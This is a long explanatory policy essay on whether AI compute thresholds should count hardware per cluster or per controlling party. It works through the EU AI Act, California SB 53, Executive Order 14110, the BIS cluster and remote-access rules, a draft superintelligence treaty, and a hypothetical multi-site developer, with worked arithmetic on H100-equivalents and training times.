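# Whether AI compute and capability thresholds should apply per cluster or per controller

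## What a threshold counts, and who owns, runs and uses AI hardware

A compute threshold is a level of computing power that triggers a legal duty. Training a large AI model takes a great deal of computing, which runs on specialised chips in data centres that hold tens of thousands of them. Models trained with more computing tend to be more capable. Legislators in Europe and the United States have used computing as a stand-in for abilities because abilities are hard to measure, especially before a model exists, while chips and arithmetic operations are much easier to count. A capability threshold is based directly on what a model can do, and applies extra safeguards or restrictions once the model can do something dangerous, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. For both kinds of threshold, someone has to decide what the limit applies to before checking whether it has been crossed.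 For computing, the choice is often between the chips in one cluster (a set of AI chips that a rule treats as one unit because they share a site, a fast network or a workload) and everything that one party controls.

Ordinary commercial deals separate these two. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has agreed to use all of the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with over 220,000 NVIDIA chips, according to its announcement *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. xAI, the AI developer that SpaceX acquired, continues to operate at a separate site, Colossus 2, as Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported when the deal became public in May. If a government set a limit of 200,000 chips, the building would exceed it. SpaceX would exceed it if the government counted by ownership, and Anthropic would exceed it if the government counted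 by use, even though Anthropic only rents the chips. Anthropic's announcement also lists up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, another 5 from Google and Broadcom, and further deals with Microsoft, NVIDIA and Fluidstack. A regulator would have to add these up if it counted by controller, but not if it counted each building separately.

### Operations and operations per second

Part of the confusion over thresholds comes from the word "compute". In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out that people use it for both the hardware and the amount of work the hardware does in training a model. That work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on a chip, while the hardware's speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). Pistillo and colleagues liken the FLOP total to the distance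 a car has travelled, and FLOP/s would then be the car's speed.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate how many operations a single chip performs from its speed and running time. An NVIDIA A100 runs at 312 trillion FLOP/s, so it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Multiplying that by the number of chips gives the total for a week-long training run.

A limit in FLOP therefore applies to computation that a developer has done or plans to do, while a limit in FLOP/s applies to computing capacity that a party has. Heim and Koessler note that a capacity limit applies to mere possession of infrastructure, which can serve finished models to customers just as well as it can train new ones. Such a limit would count all of OpenAI's computing, although Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*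 (2026) that roughly half of it went to research and training in 2025 and half to serving products.

Chips also differ in speed, so capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents rather than by counting chips. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip, 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. (Precision is the number of binary digits a chip uses for each number; chips run faster when they use fewer.) Colossus 1 mixes H100, H200 and GB200 chips, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic turns to SpaceX for Claude capacity*, so its 220,000 chips do not amount to 220,000 H100-equivalents. For the data centre at Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) gives 50,000 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips per building and projects 1.0 million H100-equivalents across eight buildings. That is 400,000 chips, each equal to 2.5 H100s.

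Epoch AI, however, converts at each chip's highest 8-bit speed rather than its 16-bit speed. Two laws could both set a limit of "100,000 H100-equivalents" and cover different data centres, so each law has to specify the precision used for the conversion.

Getting from capacity to a training run takes one multiplication and one discount. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so they deliver only a share of their rated speed, which engineers call utilisation. Take 40% as an assumption. Then for 100,000 H100-equivalents:

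100,000 × (9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × 0.4 = 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP/s

10^26 FLOP ÷ (3.96 × 10^19 FLOP/s) ≈ 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

At 50% utilisation the same run takes about 23 days, and at 30% about 39. Halving the number of chips doubles the time, so a limit on capacity is only a partial substitute for a limit on training. A developer that stays at 50,000 H100-equivalents can still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, but it needs about two months instead of one, which gives a regulator longer to notice.

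### The unit, the duty-holder and the consequence

Arguments about thresholds often treat three separate decisions as one. The first is the unit, meaning what a regulator adds up to compare with the limit. The second is the duty-holder, the party that must report, comply or pay when the total crosses the limit. The third is the consequence, which can range from filling in a form to a ban.

Besides the cluster and the controller there is another candidate for the unit, and it is the one that the European Union and California have chosen: the training run. Under a training-run threshold, the regulator totals the FLOP that went into one model, wherever the computing happened. (Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had paired such a threshold with a separate reporting limit for computing clusters.)

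In the EU, regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which follows the consolidated law as of 27 July 2026, still gives that figure. The European Commission can change it by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to do so, although experts and EU governments had urged an update and tens of models were about to exceed the threshold. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100-equivalents reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold in 70 hours.

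The threshold also carries more force than it used to. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

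California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), sets a threshold ten times higher. The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

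A total counted per training run follows the model, so nobody has to work out who owns the chips. A developer that spreads one run over three data centres with three different owners reaches the same total as one that uses a single data centre. Rules still have to specify which computing counts. SB 53's total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. The EU's recitals also include synthetic data generation. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, known as pre-training. They argue that the research linking computing to performance concerns pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and that re-measuring a model each time somebody downstream adjusts it is impractical. But they acknowledge estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training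 compute. Their 1% figure also dates from 2024, and developers have put much more computing into reinforcement learning since, so the case for leaving it out now looks weaker.

A larger gap in a training-run threshold is that it does not cover idle or general-purpose capacity. A company could assemble a million H100-equivalents and have no obligations under the threshold until it started a training run above it.

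The EU places the obligations on the model's provider, and California places them on the person who trained the model or began to train it, with heavier duties for companies above a certain size. The owner of the data centre has no duties under either threshold unless it is also the developer. But the choice of unit does not determine who has the duties. A government could count by cluster and then require reports from either the data centre's operator, which knows what hardware is there, or the customer, which knows what the hardware is doing.

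Researchers disagree about what should happen when a developer crosses a threshold. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve as a first filter. Crossing one should trigger notification and testing, and the test results should then determine which safeguards apply. They accept precautionary safeguards at the threshold as long as regulators can lift them later. Pistillo and colleagues likewise treat a threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose much stricter rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and separately forbid concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.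 They defend these low limits by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities.

That proposal uses two units together. By the earlier arithmetic, 16 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation need about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach the ban at 10^24. A small unmonitored group of chips could therefore break the monitoring rule within three weeks, but would be very unlikely to finish a banned run before being found.

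A threshold that triggers a ban also needs a more precise unit than one that triggers reporting, for which a rough unit may be adequate. If two companies both report the same 80,000 chips, the result is some duplicate paperwork, and the regulator may find it useful to compare the two filings. If the same double count triggers a ban, someone has to switch off a data centre.

### Owner, operator, tenant and developer

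Counting by controller takes two steps. Attribution assigns each piece of hardware to a party, and aggregation adds up everything assigned to that party. Attribution would be trivial if AI companies owned the chips they used, but several of the largest do not. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.25 to 2.2 million) and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both own very little of this hardware and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Google owns an enormous fleet, but outsiders can only narrow the part used by its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, to between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

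Four roles need separate names. The owner has legal title to the hardware. The operator runs it day to day and can switch it off. The tenant rents it and decides what runs on it. The model developer trains the model. The developer is usually the tenant or the owner, but it can be another company that gets its capacity from the tenant.

Abilene has a chain of this sort. Crusoe, an infrastructure company, built the campus, and Baxtel's *Crusoe* lists it as the operating company, with Oracle as its reported direct customer and OpenAI as Oracle's customer. Oracle owns the hardware, according to Epoch AI, and began delivering the racks of NVIDIA chips in June 2025, according to RCR Wireless' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership*. The workloads are OpenAI's. Oracle is therefore the owner, OpenAI is the tenant and developer, and Crusoe is probably the operator, although it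 may run the buildings and power while Oracle runs the servers. If OpenAI lent part of the site to a separate company to train its own model, that company would be the developer, and each role would belong to a different party.

None of these roles is the same as that of the controller, the party whose decisions determine what the hardware does. Colossus shows why rules use different tests for control. Anthropic chooses what work the hardware does, but either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's share-offering filing, quoted in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has also claimed a right to take the capacity back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, and Willison assumes that Musk would judge what counts as harm. A test based on daily decisions therefore points to Anthropic, while one based on the power to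 end access points at least partly to SpaceX.

The same filing describes Anthropic's capacity as spread across both Colossus sites, with SpaceX training its Grok 5 model at the second. So Colossus 1 is a single-tenant deployment (hardware reserved for one tenant, whoever owns it), while Colossus 2 is shared hardware, which several users divide among themselves. Little of this is visible from the road or in satellite images, so a regulator who counts by controller will need to see contracts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts identify cooling equipment in satellite images by counting fans, but notes that a data centre's owner and user may remain unclear.

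### An invented example

A hypothetical example with three sites combines these difficulties. A government has set a capacity limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents but has not yet said which hardware to count together. Alpha, an AI developer, owns 60% of Beta, a separate company.

| Site | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Owner | Users | Alpha's connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120,000 | A cloud provider | 40 tenants | Rents 30,000 |
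| B | 80,000 | The same cloud provider | Alpha alone | Rents all 80,000 |
| C | 60,000 | Beta, which also runs the site | Beta | Holds 60% of Beta |

A training-run threshold would be easy to apply here. At 40% utilisation, Alpha's share of Site A would reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 97 days, and Site B would reach it in about 37 days. Alpha would be the developer in either case, whoever the landlord was.

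It is harder to say who is over the capacity limit. The cloud provider owns two of the sites but doesn't choose the work its tenants do there. Alpha owns no chips in its own name, but it rents at two sites and owns 60% of Beta, the company that owns the third. Site A might count as one cluster or as forty small allotments in one building. If Alpha's stake in Beta counts, Alpha's total might include all of Beta's chips or 60% of them.

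## Counting by cluster: where one cluster ends and the next begins

A rule that counts by cluster needs a test for whether two chips are in the same cluster. Drafters have looked at where the chips are, how fast the connection between them is, and whether they work on the same job. Two American texts and one draft treaty combine these criteria differently, and the choice of combination affects the result at least as much as the numerical thresholds do.

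### One data centre and one network

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Department of Commerce to require a report from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster. The report had to give the cluster's location and total computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, the order covered machines that were in a single data centre, were "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 Gbit/s (gigabits per second), and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

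"Transitively" means that if one machine has a fast link to a second, and the second has a fast link to a third, the first and third count as connected. The definition needs the word because machines in a large data centre communicate through switches, and few pairs of them share a cable.

Dividing the capacity by the speed of an H100 gives the size of the cluster:

10^20 FLOP/s ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s) ≈ 101,000 H100-equivalents

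The order also set a threshold of 10^26 operations for a single model, which a cluster of this size reaches in about 29 days at 40% utilisation. The cluster limit applied to theoretical capacity, so an inspector could have checked it by counting chips and reading their data sheets, without knowing how heavily the chips were used.

The order did not specify a numerical precision, and an H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the same limit could mean 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or about 50,500 at 8 bits. It also did not define "datacenter", which might mean one building or a whole campus. At Abilene, someone would have to report under either definition, because one building there holds 50,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 125,000 H100s. The definition would determine whether anyone had to report for a campus whose buildings were each below the limit but together exceeded it.

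The order used the same definition for foreign customers of American cloud providers. It required Commerce to propose rules under which providers would report any foreign customer that trained a model that could help malicious hackers. For the time being, a model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the three conditions. A run of that size spread over two data centres would apparently not have qualified, so the order lost the advantage of counting by run.

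### The Commerce Department's version

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024) that kept the figure of 10^20 operations per second and raised the networking speed to 300 Gbit/s. The proposal also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre, but the bureau did not explain why.

The bureau's proposal clarified that capacity would be counted "without sparsity", which excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers quote for chips when they can skip zeros in the data. One multiply-and-add would count as two operations, as is usual in the industry. But the proposal still didn't specify a numerical precision.

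Without the single-building condition, two data centres in different cities become one cluster if a fast enough connection joins them, and a third with a fast enough connection to either one joins the same cluster. A large cloud provider connects its regions with very fast fibre, so on a literal reading its whole network might be one cluster, and counting by cluster would give nearly the same answer as counting by owner. However, the proposal kept the phrase "data center networking" without defining it, so a company could have argued that a cable between cities doesn't count.

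The duty applied to "covered U.S. persons" who were acquiring, developing or coming into possession of such a cluster, or planned to within six months. The term covered citizens, permanent residents, anyone in the United States, and organisations formed under U.S. law, including their foreign branches. They would notify the bureau every quarter and have 30 days to answer its questions. The bureau would therefore have learned about many clusters before anyone switched them on.

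At Abilene, Crusoe developed the campus and Oracle acquired the hardware, so both might have had to report the same chips. The proposal does not define possession, so it is less clear whether OpenAI "comes into possession" of a cluster by renting it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) says the rule is aimed at leading developers and cloud providers, which suggests that the bureau wanted reports from both parties to a rental. Because the rule would have required only reports, overlapping filings would have done little harm. The bureau thought that zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters at the time.

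The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* lists it as neither enacted nor finalised, and the executive order that called for it was revoked in January 2025. By then, the bureau had used the order once, for a mandatory survey of AI developers in January 2024.

### Sixteen chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, sets its limit about 6,300 times lower. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips, or a networked cluster, with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to a networked cluster if they are co-located, if the total bandwidth between separate machines exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together".

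Because the treaty joins its conditions with "or", it covers a group of machines that meets any one of them, whereas the executive order covered only a group that met them all. The opening phrase, "any set of AI chips", is broader still and could include chips with no connection to each other, although the commentary refers to interconnected chips, which is presumably what the drafters mean.

| | Executive Order 14110 | Commerce proposal | Draft treaty |
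|---|---|---|---|
| Same place | Required | Not required | Sufficient |
| Fast link | Required, over 100 Gbit/s | Required, over 300 Gbit/s | Sufficient, over 25 Gbit/s |
| Joint work | Not required | Not required | Sufficient |
| Capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second | More than 16 H100-equivalents |
| Duty-holder | Anyone who acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | US persons who do so or plan to | Governments |

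To deal with the precision problem, Scher and colleagues multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits. An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840 at 16-bit precision. At 8 bits it is twice as fast, so its score is the same (1,980 × 8 = 15,840). The precision a company uses therefore doesn't affect its score.

Their main reason for choosing 16 is a calculation of how long so small a group of chips would take to break the treaty's training limits. They assume 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic:

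16 × (1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s) × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

10^22 FLOP ÷ (1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s) ≈ 7.3 days

10^24 FLOP ÷ (1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s) ≈ 2 years

Both times are shorter than the 18 days and five years the same chips need at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, but a run at the level the treaty bans would still take two years. The authors also wanted to leave hobbyists alone. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and 25 Gbit/s is faster than internet connections outside data centres. The authors would not set the chip limit much lower because small groups of chips are hard to detect, though they accept that the treaty's technical body might have to reduce it to 8.

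The calculation assumes one uncovered group of chips per controller. If a party could use several groups, each under the limit, for the same run, it would take less than two years. To prevent this, the treaty counts chips that work together over a network as a single cluster, however far apart they are, and bars governments from breaking up, concealing or reassigning chips to take a cluster below the limit. It also bars them from rotating small stockpiles among sites to evade monitoring.

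These clauses are sensible, but an inspector cannot apply them just by looking at a building. To show that somebody split a cluster, the inspector has to know that the pieces had the same owner or user and why they were separated. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found that cluster registration alone is not enough against a determined developer and must be combined with measures such as chip tracking and whistleblowing.

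### Finding, inspecting and switching off a site

The best argument for counting by cluster is that a large data centre is hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think that physical size and power use reveal sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. Outsiders can find many sites too. Researchers at Epoch AI use satellite images and building permits, and by September 2026 their database, *AI data centers*, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. Because so few sites hold so much of the world's AI computing, a government would not need an enormous inspectorate.

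A site stays in place during an inspection, and its power can be cut. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to travel from an airport with scheduled international flights to any covered cluster within 12 hours. Its drafters point to arms control, where the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities. Most frontier models have been trained in single large data centres, which is why *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls such centralised settings an attractive lever for governing AI.

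A cluster's chip count also does not depend on which company owns or uses it. When Anthropic took over the capacity of Colossus 1, the number of chips in the building stayed the same. It would also stay the same if SpaceX transferred the data centre to a subsidiary, or sold it and rented it back, so a regulator could do the count without reading a shareholder agreement.

This argument is much stronger for the executive order's limit than for the treaty's. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could easily find sites with 1,000 chips, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They propose finding groups that small through mandatory reporting, chip distributors' sales and financial records, and interviews with technicians who build data centres. Much of that evidence is about who bought the hardware, so a government that sets a very low limit per cluster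 will end up investigating owners anyway.

### Unrelated neighbours

One of the treaty's examples of a covered cluster is three servers in the same building, each with eight H100s. Two such servers hold 16 chips, which is within the limit, and the third brings the total to 24. The example does not mention a common owner or any cable between the servers.

Suppose the building is a commercial data centre where customers rent floor space for their own machines, and each server belongs to a different company. None of the three companies has more than half the permitted number of chips. A literal reading of the definition still puts all three servers in one covered cluster as soon as the third company moves in. Moving out might not be simple, because the treaty forbids reassigning chips so that a covered cluster ceases to be one, and it requires advance notice and approval for any planned transfer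 of chips.

Scher and colleagues would perhaps accept this result. An inspector who finds three servers side by side cannot easily tell whether their owners are strangers, and somebody could connect the machines in an afternoon. The burden on owners is also limited, because they keep their chips and, if the hardware has to move to a monitored facility, can go on using it remotely, as cloud customers already do. That seems tolerable for a monitoring duty. The result would be much harder to defend if being in a cluster led to a licence fee or an order to shut down, because each company would then be liable for what its neighbours had installed.

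The problem gets worse as the limit falls, and the limit might have to fall. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. Unless the treaty's restrictions on research stopped this, keeping the same protection would mean lowering the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. By then, almost any two AI servers in a building would form a cluster.

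Requiring a fast link as well as a shared location, as the executive order did, would exclude the three strangers and match how engineers use the word "cluster". Google Cloud's documentation defines a cluster as blocks of machines joined by a high-speed network fabric, and Google Cloud gives each cluster a unique identity. An operator that keeps such records can tell a regulator where one cluster stops. But in a public cloud, strangers also share the fabric. The link requirement would separate neighbours who brought their own machines but not those who rent from the same provider, so the renters' shares of a cluster need a separate rule.

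The opposite error affects a developer with several sites. A developer with three unconnected data centres of 90,000 H100-equivalents each has 270,000 in all, but no cluster above the executive order's limit. A cloud provider that rents out a single hall of 110,000 in small pieces to universities and hospitals is over the limit. This may be the right result if the rule is meant to find places where a very large training run could happen, at least while the three sites stay unconnected. It is plainly wrong as a measure of how much computing one company commands.

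### One training run on several sites

Whether separate sites can do the work of one large site is partly an engineering question, and the answer has been changing. In October 2025 Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov worked through an extreme case in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. They chose 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with between 300 and 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a data centre near each one, with 4,800 km of optical fibre connecting the sites. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts, enough to power about 3.7 million NVIDIA Blackwell chips.

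The sites would share a single training run by dividing up the data. A model learns in steps, processing a large batch of text at each one. In the imagined network, every site keeps a copy of the model and processes a portion of each batch. Each site calculates how the model's parameters should change and exchanges the result with the other sites. All the sites then apply the same combined update and begin the next step.

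The scheme could fail if sites spend too long waiting for data from one another. Sevilla and Troynikov allow about five seconds of computing for each step and a quarter of a second for the exchange, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. Distance is a small problem, since a signal needs only about 24 milliseconds to cover the network. The volume of data is a larger problem, because each link between neighbouring sites would have to carry 6 million Gbit/s, far more than any ordinary internet connection. But they calculate that the whole network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres.

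Under the executive order, these sites would have counted as 23 clusters. Under the Commerce proposal they would probably have counted as one, since the links are 20,000 times faster than the proposal's minimum. The executive order would still have covered every site, because even the smallest in the study has room for about 110,000 Blackwell chips, or some 275,000 H100-equivalents at the rate used for Abilene. Each would have had to be reported separately, so the government would have known where all the hardware was, but not that it was being used for the same model. That is a modest loss for a register, but it would be a serious one for a cap on how much compute anyone may use at once.

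Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to split a cluster across linked sites. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid took over 55 months to process, according to Sevilla and Troynikov, and utilities hesitate to build for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. But every extra link can fail, and a company with sites in several states has to satisfy several sets of authorities. Sevilla and Troynikov expect developers to prefer single campuses as long as they can get the power, and to use linked sites mainly for clusters above 10 gigawatts.

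Some companies have already trained models across sites. Google DeepMind used more than one data centre for its first Gemini model, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, although the number of sites and the distances between them are not public. Sevilla and Troynikov write that Google later split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. Epoch AI also reports, in a review of the power demands of frontier training, that Google DeepMind has trained models across multiple campuses. In May 2025 NVIDIA tested multi-site training on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 km apart.

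Microsoft has announced plans for a network of large data centres in different regions, including its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, that can train models together. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the semiconductor research company SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. None of these cases involves hiding anything, but a definition limited to one building would count one project as several.

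Models can also be trained over the public internet, on hardware from many volunteers or small firms. Epoch AI finds that this kind of training has been growing about 20-fold a year and is technically feasible at frontier scale, but considers it unlikely that such projects will gather frontier amounts of computing this decade. The American definitions would not cover such a project as a whole, because home connections are far too slow. The draft treaty would, because the chips are networked to work together. But it is hard to say whom a government should approach about a cluster that belongs to thousands of people in different countries. The drafters prefer to gather chips into declared facilities, which does not help much with hardware that people keep at home.

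### Only Site A is over the limit

If the hypothetical government with a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents adopted the executive order's conditions, chips would count together only if they shared a data centre and a fast network. Site A, with 120,000, would then be over the limit if one network connected its machines. Site B, with 80,000, and Site C, with 60,000, would be under it. If the cloud provider ran a fast enough cable between its two sites, A and B, they could count as one cluster of 200,000 under the Commerce Department's wording. Under the draft treaty's limit of 16, all three sites would be covered clusters with or without the cable.

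If compute is counted by data centre, the provider has to report Site A, where it has 40 tenants and perhaps nobody is training anything large. Alpha rents a quarter of Site A and all of Site B, a total of 110,000 H100-equivalents not counting its stake in Beta, but it has no cluster of its own above the limit. It could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP at Site B without the government's cluster rule applying to that site.

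## Counting by controller: whose hardware is added together

Under a rule that counts by controller, Alpha's rented capacity at Sites A and B goes into one total, although the two sites have nothing to do with each other. One formula covers both attribution and aggregation. For a party p, the total is

T(p) = Σ C(h) × s(p, h)

where C(h) is the capacity of a piece of hardware h in H100-equivalents, s(p, h) is the share of it that the rule attributes to p, and the sum runs over all hardware, wherever it is. Each share lies between 0 and 1. Alpha rents a quarter of Site A, so if the rule counts rented capacity, Alpha's share of the site is 0.25 and the site adds 120,000 × 0.25 = 30,000 to its total.

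Capacity is easy to determine, and nearly all the disagreements are about what share of each chip to attribute to each party. If the shares of every chip add up to 1, each chip counts exactly once and the totals of all parties add up to the world's stock of chips. If a rule attributes a chip in full to both its owner and its tenant, the shares add up to 2. This double counting does little harm in a register but a good deal in a ban. If the shares add up to less than 1, some hardware counts against nobody, and companies will presumably use that hardware to stay under the threshold.

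### Title, operation and the choice of workloads

Title is the easiest test to apply, because purchases leave invoices, customs records and entries in company accounts. The cloud provider in the example holds title to 200,000 H100-equivalents, Beta to 60,000 and Alpha to none. Among real developers, OpenAI rents nearly all of its hardware, so a limit based on title would hardly affect it, while the companies it rents from would use up their own limits by serving it.

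A test based on legal title is also easy to evade. A developer that owns 200,000 chips could sell them to a bank, rent them back the next day and reduce its counted total to zero without interrupting a training run.

A test of physical operation counts hardware toward whoever runs it. If a cloud provider runs its own sites, this gives the same totals as a test of legal title, but the totals might differ at a site like Abilene. A regulator who wants a machine switched off needs to know who operates it, but an operator's total is a poor measure of how much computing power it commands. A company that ran buildings for ten rival developers would have the largest total, even if it had no right to train models on the machines.

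If the controller is whoever has the contractual right to choose workloads, then the tenant is the controller. Under this test Alpha has 30,000 at Site A and 80,000 at Site B, and the total of 110,000 is over the limit of 100,000. The other 39 tenants of Site A share the remaining 90,000. The provider's count is zero when both sites are fully let. Any unlet capacity counts as the provider's, because nobody else has a right to use it.

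| Test | Cloud provider | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 200,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| Physical operation | 200,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| Right to choose workloads | 0 | 110,000 | 60,000 |

If the limit is meant to restrain what one developer can do, the right to choose workloads seems clearly the best of these tests. It also takes the most work, because the regulator has to see the contracts, measure each tenant's actual share of a shared site, and track any capacity a tenant passes on. If Alpha lends 20,000 H100-equivalents to a partner laboratory for a year and keeps no say over them, they count toward the partner's total for that year. Capacity is harder to assign when the landlord has a right of recall, as Musk claims to have over Colossus 1, because the tenant chooses the workloads only until the landlord objects.

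### An export rule based on who gets the computing power

American export controls have recently moved from regulating the possession of chips towards regulating their use. For years they applied to shipping chips but not to renting them out. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. The bureau reaffirmed this position in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent one in a third country.

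The bureau changed this with an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 while the bureau was still collecting comments. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China, and companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. (Whether a limit should depend on nationality at all is a separate question, for a later section.)

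This test applies regardless of who owns the chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a Malaysian landlord with an American lender would need a licence to serve a covered customer at sufficient scale, even through an intermediary, because the rule also covers indirect access. If a data centre starts serving a covered company after the chips arrive, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must apply for a licence at that point. The duty therefore stays with the supply side, even though the test is about the customer.

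The limit is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". This is the same product of speed and number of bits that Scher and colleagues use, so an H100 scores 15,840:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch for a limit of about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s need about 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has set its limit well below what a leading developer uses for one model.

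The bureau attributes computing power by customer and parent company, but it does not add up everything a customer rents worldwide. It counts the computing power in a single data centre or a group of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A customer with 500 H100s at each of three unconnected data centres, or 1,500 in total, would apparently stay under the limit.

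It is also unclear whether different customers count together. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building, each is under the limit, but their combined total is over it. The bureau's introduction to the rule doesn't settle this, because it refers to access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, tells its clients that the threshold and how it aggregates are key issues to raise in comments.

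To apply the rule, a data centre has to know who owns its customers. The bureau expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's checks, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not supply this information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. Nobody knows yet how well such checks will work, but the bureau evidently thinks that data centres can look up a customer's parent company. A capacity limit based on the right to choose workloads would need the same information, and someone would also have to combine it across all data centres.

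### When one company owns another

Beta owns and runs Site C and formally chooses the workloads there. But Alpha holds 60% of Beta, and that voting majority normally lets it appoint Beta's board, which can tell the engineers what to run.

A drafter can deal with this in two ways. Under full attribution, everything Beta has counts as Alpha's once Alpha's stake passes a cut-off, and nothing does below it. Under proportional attribution, Alpha's share of Beta's hardware equals its share of the company:

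Full attribution: 110,000 + 60,000 = 170,000

Proportional attribution: 110,000 + (0.6 × 60,000) = 146,000

With a limit of 100,000 Alpha is over in both cases. With a limit of 150,000 the method would decide the outcome.

Full attribution fits the purpose of a capacity limit better. A shareholder with 60% of Beta's votes can direct all of its machines, or none if it leaves Beta alone. A regulator who worries about what Alpha could do with its computing power should therefore count all 60,000. Proportional attribution would suit a levy, where the aim is to divide a bill fairly.

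Proportional attribution also produces strange results for passive investors. An index fund that held 5% of a group of companies with 3 million H100-equivalents between them would be assigned 150,000, which would put it over the limit even though it could not choose any of the workloads.

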